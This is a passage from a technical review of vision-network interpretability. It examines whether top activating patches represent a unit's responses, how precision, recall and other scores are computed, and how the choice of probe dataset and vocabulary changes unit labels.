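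Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a photograph *q* and a set of references *E*. The program calculates how much closer each photograph is to the strongly activating references *E*<sup>+</sup> than to the weakly activating ones *E*<sup>−</sup>:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If *q*<sup>+</sup> is the photograph that really activates the unit more and *q*<sup>−</sup> is the other, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

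$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}$$

The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks. Suppose that *q*<sup>+</sup> has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while *q*<sup>−</sup> has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(*q*<sup>+</sup>) is 0.30, Δ(*q*<sup>−</sup>) is −0.10, and the difference is 0.40. With α = 6.25, *p* is about 0.92. (The published value of α is 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above about 0.65, and many reported scores are far higher. It is probably a divisor, and 1 / 0.16 is 6.25.)

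Zimmermann and colleagues compared the program with the human answers from the nine-network study. The correlation across individual units was 0.80, close to the 0.82 they estimate is the maximum given the noise in the human data. They also tested the score's predictions on 236 new participants, using the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder.

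They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references because people had done best with them. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This result goes further than the nine-network comparison, which had found no benefit from accuracy but also no clear harm when people saw photographs.

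However, the score measures only whether a unit's strongest images look alike and differ from its weakest ones. Even units in an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many respond to colour. The program also can't separate an eye from the face around it, so the score, like the original task, is weak evidence of what causes a unit to activate. It is a fast substitute for people on that task, but it doesn't replace the covering test.

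### Synthetic images in current work

Researchers still use activation maximisation, sometimes on very different models. Bladon and Bent applied it to a model that predicts human brain activity and found that the image with the highest predicted activation for a face region was not clearly the most recognisable as a face.

Two other studies from 2026, *AnyBottle* and the one by Dravid and colleagues, rely on photographs first. The agent in *AnyBottle* can also edit images, which addresses the argument about causes differently from optimisation. Removing only a dog's eyes tests whether they matter, and the picture still looks fairly natural, but the agent needs a hypothesis about the eyes first. Optimisation doesn't need one, so it may still be better at revealing a pattern nobody had thought to look for.

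On this evidence, photographs are the better default for explaining units to people. But the evidence is narrower than the number of participants suggests, because overlapping teams ran all the experiments on people and tested essentially one way of making synthetic images. The experiments don't rule out that a better method, or one designed for transformers, would match or outperform photographs.

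A more decisive experiment would use images edited to separate features that usually occur together, such as a dog's face without eyes and an eye without a face. Participants would see photographs, synthetic images from several methods, or both, and then predict which edited image activates the unit more. If synthetic images isolate causes, participants who see them should predict better than those who see only photographs, especially for units where the two kinds of image suggest different answers.

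## Whether the top of the ranking represents the rest of a unit's responses

The top fifteen patches from a probe dataset of 50,000 images cover 0.03% of the dataset, and critics argue that they reveal little about the unit's responses to the other 49,985 images. Borowski and colleagues mention a version of this criticism aimed at synthetic images, and it applies equally to top patches. Something that activates a unit to 70% of its maximum may never appear among them.

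The disagreement is about the lower-ranked patches. If a unit's top patches show dogs, the lower-ranked ones might show blurred or partly hidden dogs, in which case "dog" is a fair summary of the unit, or they might show something else.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a researcher picks an activation threshold and treats every image above it as a detection. Precision is the proportion of detected images that contain the concept. Recall is the proportion of images containing the concept that are detected. A good detector needs both to be high at the same threshold.

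In this invented example, a concept occurs in 500 of 50,000 images and fills all of a unit's top 60.

| Images above the threshold | With the concept | Without it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60 / 500 = 12% |
| 2,250 | 250 | 2,000 | 250 / 2,250 = 11% | 250 / 500 = 50% |

This unit's precision is 100% on its top 60 images, above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. But at a threshold low enough to catch half of the concept's images, the unit also responds to eight wrong images for every right one, a precision of 11%. That is still 11 times the concept's 1% share of the dataset, so the unit provides some information.

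### Testing supposed object detectors in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the rest. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in conv5, fc6 and fc7.

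One measure was the precision of the top 60 images, counting the largest share from any one ImageNet class. Another, called CCMAS, compares a unit's average activation for a class, *μ<sub>A</sub>*, with its average for all other images, *μ<sub>¬A</sub>*:

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Averages of 19 and 1 give 18 / 20 = 0.9. Even with a value that seems this high, the responses can overlap a lot, because the calculation uses only averages. If a class has 1,241 images and only 1% of the other 720,000 activate the unit as strongly, those 7,200 images outnumber the class by almost six to one.

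The remaining measures account for misses and false alarms. Recall at perfect precision measures how many images of a class activate the unit more than every image from every other class. Maximum informedness is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold, where specificity is the proportion of images from other classes that fall below the threshold.

The same units scored very differently on different measures. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a CCMAS above 0.9, and 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. But the highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for a Monarch butterfly unit with a top-60 precision of 0.97. At least one image of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

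Another Monarch unit, in fc6, had 59 Monarchs among its top 60 images. Gale and colleagues point out that these are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, but 60 images could never include more than 5% of them. It is more informative that the unit had zero activation for 72 Monarchs, and that about 99% of the images above the threshold with the best informedness (0.82) were not Monarchs.

The 99% partly reflects how rare Monarchs are. They make up only 0.17% of the images, so a unit that exceeded its threshold on 95% of them and on only 5% of the other images would still have a precision of about 3%. An informedness of 0.82 means that no more than 18% of the other images were above the threshold, so the unit separates Monarchs from most images fairly well, though it can't identify one on its own.

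Gale and colleagues conclude that networks like AlexNet have no object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that this depends partly on terminology, and suggest that one reasonable standard would be an activation threshold at which precision and recall are both above 50%. Their main test uses ImageNet's classes, which puts broader detectors at a disadvantage. A unit that responds equally to all dogs would score badly because ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds.

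They partly addressed this by combining three classes of bus. They examined the units that Network Dissection had rated as the best bus detectors in three newer networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and a VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but buses made up less than 75% of the top 60 images for every unit.

### Different labels for different activation ranges

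Low precision doesn't show what the other images above the threshold have in common. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tried to find out by labelling several activation ranges of each unit separately. They built on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, in which Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection to logical formulas such as "cat OR dog" but labelled only the highest activations.

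La Rosa and colleagues collected a unit's non-zero activations at every position in the dataset and clustered them into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the formula of three concepts whose labelled pixels best overlapped the positions with activations in that range. Their main network was a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

The lowest range usually had an uninformative label, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same kinds of label, so these ranges were called unspecialised. Among 128 randomly chosen units, the lowest range was unspecialised in 93% and the next lowest in 37%. The top three ranges were almost never unspecialised. Researchers who ignore a unit's weakest activations therefore probably miss little that they could name, but those who ignore the middle ranges probably miss more.

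Some units became more specific as activation rose. One responded to streets at every activation level, but in increasingly particular settings, so its top patches would suggest too narrow a label. Another unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges, so its top patches would show only some of what it responded to. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas had found this for 31% of units when considering only the highest activations.

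The 85% figure is rough. La Rosa and colleagues describe the judgement as subjective, and formulas that allow three concepts can easily include an unrelated one that adds little. The labels also fitted loosely, with an average overlap score of 0.09 in the highest range. Still, the comparison suggests that top patches make many units look simpler than they are.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a unit in the last block of a ResNet-50 whose strongest images show snowmobiles, skis and sleds. At lower activations the unit responds to dogs and similar animals, possibly because of sled dogs. A neighbouring unit responds to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level, so a good label for it is "bird", not the particular kind in its top patches.

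### A unit that holds up across its range

The best-documented reply to the critics comes from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of a family of ten GoogLeNet units that each respond to curves at a particular angle. The researchers examined one unit, 3b:379, especially closely. To see how it behaved below its maximum, they divided its activations into bins of width 100 and drew the same number of random images from each. Cammarata then labelled more than 800 of these images by hand without seeing their activations.

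He sorted them into curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred angle. The labels matched the activations well. The unit responded most strongly to clear curves, and its weaker responses were often to curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Curves at very different angles gave the most negative values before rectification. For this unit, the top patches do represent a pattern that continues in weaker form further down the ranking.

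Some images activated the unit even though Cammarata had seen no curve in them. Cammarata and colleagues traced these activations back to the previous layer and found subtle curves in many of the images. They suggest that the unit was better at detecting curves than Cammarata, who had begun to see afterimages after looking at so many. This is plausible, but it uses the network's own activations to correct the labels that were meant to test the network.

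They also didn't report a precision-recall curve. The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and strongly active in far fewer, so even a low rate of labelling mistakes among the images that don't activate it could greatly lower the measured recall. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 image crops activate a unit strongly and all show curves, while 89,000 don't activate it at all. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of those 89,000 crops, that adds 890 false "misses", and the measured recall of a perfect detector falls to 100 / 990, or about 10%. Gale and colleagues avoided this kind of human labelling by using ImageNet's classes, though wrong class labels could cause a similar problem.

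Because clear curves are scarce in photographs, Cammarata and colleagues drew their own. They varied the angle and curvature systematically, and tested whether colour and filling mattered. The drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. The drawings directly test whether the unit responds to curves in general, which a small set of top photographs can't do. However, tiny changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically.

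The study shows that a unit can behave consistently across its range, but a curve is a simple shape and layer 3b is only partway through the network. Testing a dog detector the same way would be much harder, because it would require drawing every kind of dog at every angle. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because they are easy to test, so we can't infer much from the result about how common such units are in higher layers.

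### Whether the strongest activations matter most

Max pooling keeps only the strongest activation in each window, but that activation may still be weak compared with the unit's strongest activations in the whole dataset. Someone who defends top patches can therefore cite max pooling only as partial support for the claim that lower activations, though less consistent, matter less to the network.

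Cammarata and colleagues estimated importance by multiplying each activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, 100 activations of 10 count as much as one activation of 1,000. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total for 3b:379. The other 45% came from images that the labeller put in neither group, even though this unit was chosen as a clear case.

Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect on the network's output directly. They set each channel of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how this changed the accuracy and the loss (a measure of how wrong the predicted probabilities are) on each of 50,000 validation images. Their impact score *I<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) for channel *k* and image *x* averages the two changes. They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated how much of the total impact came from the top fraction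 *β* of the images *D*:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta|D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Top images | Share of the dataset | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
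| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Strong activations do matter more. Each of the top 15 images has nearly nine times the impact of an average image, and almost eleven times in the last block. But 15 images are so few that together they account for only about a quarter of one per cent of the total impact. Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread "quite evenly" over the images, which fits the first layer much better than the last block, where the top tenth of images accounts for nearly two-fifths of the impact.

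Using zero as the replacement value probably affects these figures. A channel's average activation over an image is rarely exactly zero, so setting it to zero disturbs almost every image, including those where the activation was close to its usual level. Replacing the activation with that usual level might give the strongest images a larger share.

La Rosa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed one activation range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Removing the highest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, while removing any one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8%. These effects are too large to come from a single unit, so the researchers probably removed each range from every unit in the layer at once. The top 0.5% had about as much effect as whole lower ranges, which should contain many more activations, but the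 lower ranges clearly affected predictions too.

On both measurements, the top patches show the activations with the largest individual effects, but most of a unit's total effect comes from activations they don't show.

### Sampling below the top

The simplest improvement is to display images from several activation levels. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) does this for features found by a sparse autoencoder, and shows these images beside those for the most similar single unit. Drawing the same number of images from each level, as in the curve study, ensures that strong activations appear, since a random sample would contain hardly any. But the display then needs to show how common each level is, or readers will think strong responses are much more frequent than they are.

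Images with very low activations also help show what a unit responds to. When Borowski and colleagues compared ways of presenting reference images, people tended to predict activations better if they saw weakly activating images alongside strongly activating ones. For example, if a unit's strongest images are all dogs on grass and its weakest include dogs indoors, the reader has reason to suspect that the unit is responding to the grass.

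Oikarinen and Weng replaced the single label with a weighted list of up to ten concepts. The list for the snow unit begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the unit's activation for a new image, a program estimates the probability that each concept is present, multiplies it by the concept's weight, and adds the results. Their method chooses the concepts and weights using images from the whole activation range.

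They tested these predictions on 10,000 held-out ImageNet images. For units near the end of the ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN, which all concentrate on the highest activations. Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. They also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. On a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.07, so a short list of nameable concepts leaves out most of what these units do.

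### Scoring a label on more than the top images

The way researchers score a label can hide the problem or expose it. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compare 18 scoring methods, including those used in 19 earlier studies. To illustrate the problem, they use the example of a unit that responds only to pets. In a dataset of six images, the unit is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

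| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall", because it treats the label as predicting the unit's activation. The table uses the definitions given earlier.)

Checking whether the top images fit a label measures only precision. For a unit that responds to pets, precision can't distinguish the label "pet" from the broader "animal", and recall alone can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". Intersection over union gives "pet" the highest score because it penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow.

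Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks that any scoring method should pass. The first randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, to mimic a description that is too specific. The second adds labels to images without the concept, to mimic a description that is too general. The score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

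One of the methods that failed is the mean activation difference, a unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the rest. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on the 500 images with a concept and 0 on the other 49,500, so the difference is 10. If half the labels are removed, the labelled images still average 10, and the rest now average 2,500 / 49,750 = 0.05. The score falls only to 9.95, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. Rott Shaham and colleagues had scored MAIA's descriptions with a close variant of this measure, so their favourable results may partly reflect its failure to penalise descriptions that are too specific.

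Passing both checks doesn't guarantee that a method is reliable, and even a good method needs enough images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a score from a finite dataset may be from its true value. For precision and recall, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error is no more than

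$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of images that count towards the score. For precision, these are the images above the threshold. With 60 images and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is about 0.18, so a measured precision of 75% could correspond to a true value anywhere from 57% to 93%. For recall, only images containing the concept count, and a rare concept may have very few. Yan and colleagues therefore also propose reporting a set of candidate labels for each unit, with a stated probability that the set includes the right one.

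These methods could settle how well top patches represent a unit's responses in higher layers. Researchers would take a few hundred random units and have people label images from every activation level without seeing the activations, as in the curve study. They would then test whether a label based on the top patches predicts activations on new images as well as a label based on the whole range. If the top-patch labels did nearly as well for most units, the critics' examples would be exceptions. Researchers should also break down the results by how much each activation level affects the output, since a label that fails only where the unit has little influence may still be good enough.

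## How the choice of dataset changes the result

Displaying patches from every activation level doesn't show how a unit responds to kinds of images missing from the probe dataset. If the dataset contains no snowmobiles, the top-ranked patches may show sleds or motorbikes, and a reader can't tell from them whether a snowmobile would activate the unit more.

### Rare patterns and patterns that occur together

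A dataset can also miss things by chance. If a pattern occurs in a proportion *p* of all images, the probability that at least one of *N* randomly drawn images contains it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

The table applies this to a pattern found once in 100,000 images. The last column assumes that the pattern activates the unit more than anything else does.

| Probe images | Expected number with the pattern | Chance of at least one | Chance that it fills all of the top nine |
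|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | almost none |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | almost none |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 1,280,000 | 12.8 | over 99.99% | 89% |

ImageNet has 50,000 validation images and about 1.28 million training images. A researcher using only the validation images would miss this pattern more often than not. If it appeared, it would probably take only one of the top nine places, and a reader might well dismiss it as an oddity.

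These figures are only a guide, because real datasets aren't random samples of everything a camera can record. ImageNet's photographs cover 1,000 chosen classes, so some patterns are far more common there than elsewhere, and others will never appear even in a larger sample of the same kind.

Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold limits the scores for rare things as well as for very common ones. If horses cover 0.01% of the pixels in a dataset, the overlap can't exceed about 0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02, even if the channel's thresholded activation covers every horse pixel. This is below the 0.04 cut-off, so the same channel could count as a horse detector on one dataset and not on another.

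A larger dataset doesn't help separate features that always occur together. Yan and colleagues imagine a network for chest X-rays with a unit that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If most of the cloudy lungs in the probe dataset come from that hospital, the top patches will show both features, and adding more X-rays from the same sources won't change that. X-rays of cloudy lungs from another hospital could show which feature the unit responds to.

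### The labels a dataset allows

A dataset's annotations limit the result too, because a method that picks from a fixed list can't give a label that isn't on it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) measured this on output units, where the right label is the name of the class. Broden's labels included the names of only 267 of the 365 scene classes in one network, so Network Dissection could not give the exact name for the other 98 units. It gave the exact name for 44% of the 267 units whose class names were among the labels.

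CLIP-Dissect lets a researcher vary the probe images and the vocabulary separately. An image-and-text model scores how well each word fits each image, and the method picks the word whose scores best match a unit's activations. Oikarinen and Weng applied it to the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and measured how similar in meaning the chosen words were to the class names, where 1 is a perfect match.

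| Probe images | Vocabulary | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common English words | 0.37 |
| Broden | 20,000 common English words | 0.39 |
| ImageNet validation | 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 20,000 common English words | 0.52 |
| ImageNet validation | Broden's labels | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation | ImageNet's class names | 0.97 |

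CIFAR-100's training set and ImageNet's validation set both have 50,000 images, so dataset size can't explain the difference between 0.37 and 0.53. Image quality may explain some of it, because CIFAR-100's photographs are only 32 pixels wide. The choice of vocabulary mattered even more than the choice of images, although the setup in the last row amounts to giving the method the answers. Hidden units have no official names to check their labels against, so we don't know whether those labels depend as much on the dataset.

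### One network, different images

Zhou and colleagues' mixed probe dataset shows how much a ranking can depend on which images are included. Object photographs took 78 of the object network's top 100 places at layer fc7. If the dataset had contained only the 108,000 scene photographs, scenes would have filled all 100 places, and the object network would have looked like a second scene network. The effect depends on depth, since the two networks' preferences differed clearly only from the fourth convolutional layer on. These rankings were for whole layers, so rankings for single units might depend on the dataset more or less.

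Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested single units. They applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet-18, which classifies scenes, using two parts of Broden separately. One was ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and the other was Pascal, with 10,103. In the network's last block, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off on both datasets, and 60 of these received very different labels. (The paper's appendix counts 69 and doesn't explain the difference.)

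| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Overlap | Label from Pascal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as similar and the other three as different. "Runway" and "airplane" are related mainly because airplanes stand on runways, so this unit could be responding to either.

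Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents explain the differences. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Images of the same kind of scene also differ. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Another possible explanation is that the units are polysemantic and each dataset reveals a different part of what they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues rule this out because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But this check isn't conclusive because, as explained earlier, a unit that responds to every horse would still score low for "horse" on ADE20k if that dataset has few horses. So unit 239 could still respond to both pool tables and horses.

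Each dataset has its own list of labels, so the comparison changes the annotations as well as the images. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the lists of labels rather than the images.

The dataset affects directions, or weighted combinations of units, as well as single units. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues used each of two datasets to find the direction that best separated images with the concept from images without it. Both directions usually separated the images well, but their average cosine similarity was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. A ranking of patches along such a direction therefore depends on both the dataset used to find the direction and the dataset that supplies the patches, which may be the same one.

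Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a language model, could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attribute this partly to BERT's geometry and partly to common text collections covering only "narrow slices" of possible English sentences. Photograph collections are narrow in a similar way, although the BERT result is not evidence about vision networks.

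### How much a larger sample helps

The limit that Yan and colleagues derived for the error in one label's score becomes wider when a method chooses the best of many labels, because each one has its own chance of scoring well by luck. For a list of |*C*| labels, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no score differs from its true value by more than

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C| / \delta)}{2n}}$$

Accuracy is the proportion of images on which the label and the unit agree, so *n* is the total number of probe images. For recall, *n* is again the number of probe images that contain the concept. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many images. The limit also means that the true score of the label the method picks is at most 2*r* below that of the best label on the list.

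The table uses a list of 1,198 labels, about as many as Broden has, and *δ* = 0.05. The rare concept occurs in 1 in 1,000 images.

| Probe images | Limit on the error in accuracy | Expected images with the rare concept | Limit on the error in its recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.1 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.33 |

("None" means that the formula gives no useful limit, because recall can't be off by more than 1.)

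50,000 images are plenty for measuring accuracy but too few for measuring the recall of a rare concept. Accuracy isn't much use here, though, because if a concept appears in one in 1,000 images, a unit that never responds is still 99.9% accurate. Simulations by Yan and colleagues fit the theory, with errors falling roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* and, for a rare concept, recall needing far more images than accuracy, precision or intersection over union.

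Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect on units of a ResNet-50, using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet images. As the dataset changed size, one unit's label varied between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's between "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". They judge that the labels became more accurate with more images, but they show only a few examples and don't count how often this happened.

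*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports a similar trend for circuits, the sets of connections in a vision transformer that matter for recognising a class. For each class, the study repeated the search for circuits 20 times at each of five sample sizes, from 8 to 128 images. The circuits from different runs overlapped more as the samples grew.

The limit that Yan and colleagues derive assumes that the probe images are independent random draws from the distribution of interest, so it does not account for the difference between ADE20k and Pascal. A million photographs of objects would give a very precise estimate of a unit's score on such photographs, but little information about how the unit responds to X-rays.

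### Testing whether a label is stable

A researcher with only one dataset can test how much a label depends on the images in it. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. They draw images at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size, and then label the unit again. They do this 100 times. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original images, so a label that depends on one unusual photograph will disappear in more than a third of the runs. They keep the most frequent label, then the next most frequent, and so on until the kept labels account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

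This costs little, because the network's activations need calculating only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the total time.

| Network | Network Dissection: runs giving the commonest label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: runs giving the commonest label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
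| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

(All figures are averages over units.)

Two runs of Network Dissection on the ResNet-50 should give a unit the same label at least 63% of the time (0.79 squared), so chance alone would change at most 37% of labels, including changes between near-synonyms. Ramaswamy and colleagues found very different labels for 49% to 56% of units, so the choice of dataset probably has an effect beyond chance. However, the two studies used different networks, and the ConvNeXt result shows that label stability can vary greatly between networks.

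A stable label can still be wrong. If horses are missing from the original dataset, they will be missing from all 100 copies. The probability Yan and colleagues give for their set of labels holds only if the right label is on the list and scores better than the others by a clear margin. Their proof also assumes the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images.

A unit's label can change even when the content of the probe images stays the same. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added faint random noise to the probe images of a scene-trained VGG-16. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. It changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. MILAN's descriptions also changed, more in the last convolutional layers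 than in the first.

A unit's label can change even when its top patches don't change much. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which captions a unit's most activating image crops and summarises the captions with a language model. Across 500 random pairs of output units, the similarity of the units' top ten images had a correlation of 0.44 with the similarity of their labels. Image similarity therefore accounts for only about 19% of the variation in label similarity, so comparisons between datasets should include the patches as well as the labels.

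### Matching the dataset to the network's use

Some dependence on the dataset is harmless. If unit 239 does respond to both horses and pool tables, "pool table" is the more useful label for someone who uses the network only on photographs of rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and warn that explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset.

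A matched dataset can also reveal things that would not show up in a more general one. The faint watermarks that Achtibat and colleagues discovered were on ImageNet's own training photographs, and a cleaner collection would not have shown that a channel responded to them. Specialised uses need images from the relevant field. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, for its medical case study, together with an image-and-text model made for that field.

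Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how well a probe dataset matches a network's training data. They kept the network's earlier layers, reset its final layer, and retrained that layer on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. If the probe images covered everything the final layer needs, the copy should agree with the original almost every time. The two agreed on 63.7% of images when the probe dataset was Pascal and 75.7% when it was ADE20k. Agreement reached 89.3% for a bird-classifying network whose probe images were much like its training data.

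These figures depend on the size of each dataset as well as its content. Pascal has about 28 images for each of the 365 scene classes and ADE20k has about 54, so a small random sample of the original training data might also do badly. The test would be more informative with datasets of equal size.

Matching the dataset to the training data is sound as long as the researcher claims only to describe the unit in that setting. It doesn't help an auditor who wants to know how the network might fail on unusual images, because things that occur together in the training data will also occur together in a matched dataset. For many recent models, nobody outside the company that trained them can match the data. Meta, for example, has not released the training images for DINOv3.

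### Training images, pooled datasets and generated images

Using the training images gives the largest matched dataset, and for ImageNet it would greatly reduce the risk of missing a rare pattern. But a network may respond unusually strongly to particular images it has trained on, so the top patches might reflect memorised photographs more than a general pattern. Girshick and colleagues used held-out images, as did MILAN and *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. These studies didn't compare the top patches from training and held-out images for the same units, so it is unclear how serious the problem is. A simple precaution is to rank both sets and look for patterns that appear only among the training images.

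Combining several datasets covers more kinds of image. In the CLIP-Dissect comparison, adding Broden to ImageNet's validation images made almost no difference (0.52 against 0.53), but the test used units that stand for ImageNet classes, which ImageNet already covers well. Combining datasets can also hide a pattern. For example, using invented activations, if horses activate unit 239 at around 12 and pool tables at around 8, the combined top nine will show only horses. Separate displays for each dataset would show both.

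Generated images can cover concepts that an existing dataset lacks. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) first measures a unit's activation on photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and keeps the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones. A language model then proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the best three. For one unit, the method began with "pool table" and found that "weightlifting" activated the unit more strongly.

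On average, fixed vocabularies had missed about 25% of the concepts LINE found. LINE also did better than three other methods on the CoSy benchmark, but CoSy tests labels on generated images, which favours LINE because it chose its labels using generated images too. Describe-and-Dissect's labels predicted activations from image to image better than LINE's did for both networks trained on scenes. LINE may have been at a disadvantage there because it started from ImageNet's classes. It also can't find a pattern that the language model never suggests or that the image generator draws badly.

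A partial remedy is to test each proposed label on new images. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) counts an image as activating a unit if it reaches at least 80% of the unit's maximum. The first two suggestions for one unit were both "sideboard", but only about 21% of the new sideboard images reached that level. The next suggestion, "buffet", passed the test. This method catches labels that fail on new images, but it can't reveal a pattern that nobody has proposed.

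Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the images by ranking the same units on several datasets of equal size, using one open vocabulary for all of them. Comparing random halves of each dataset would show how much changes by chance. If labels and patches differed much more between datasets than between halves, the content of the images would be responsible. People could then test the competing labels on new images from every dataset to see whether a unit like 239 responds to pool tables, horses or both.

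### What to report with the patches

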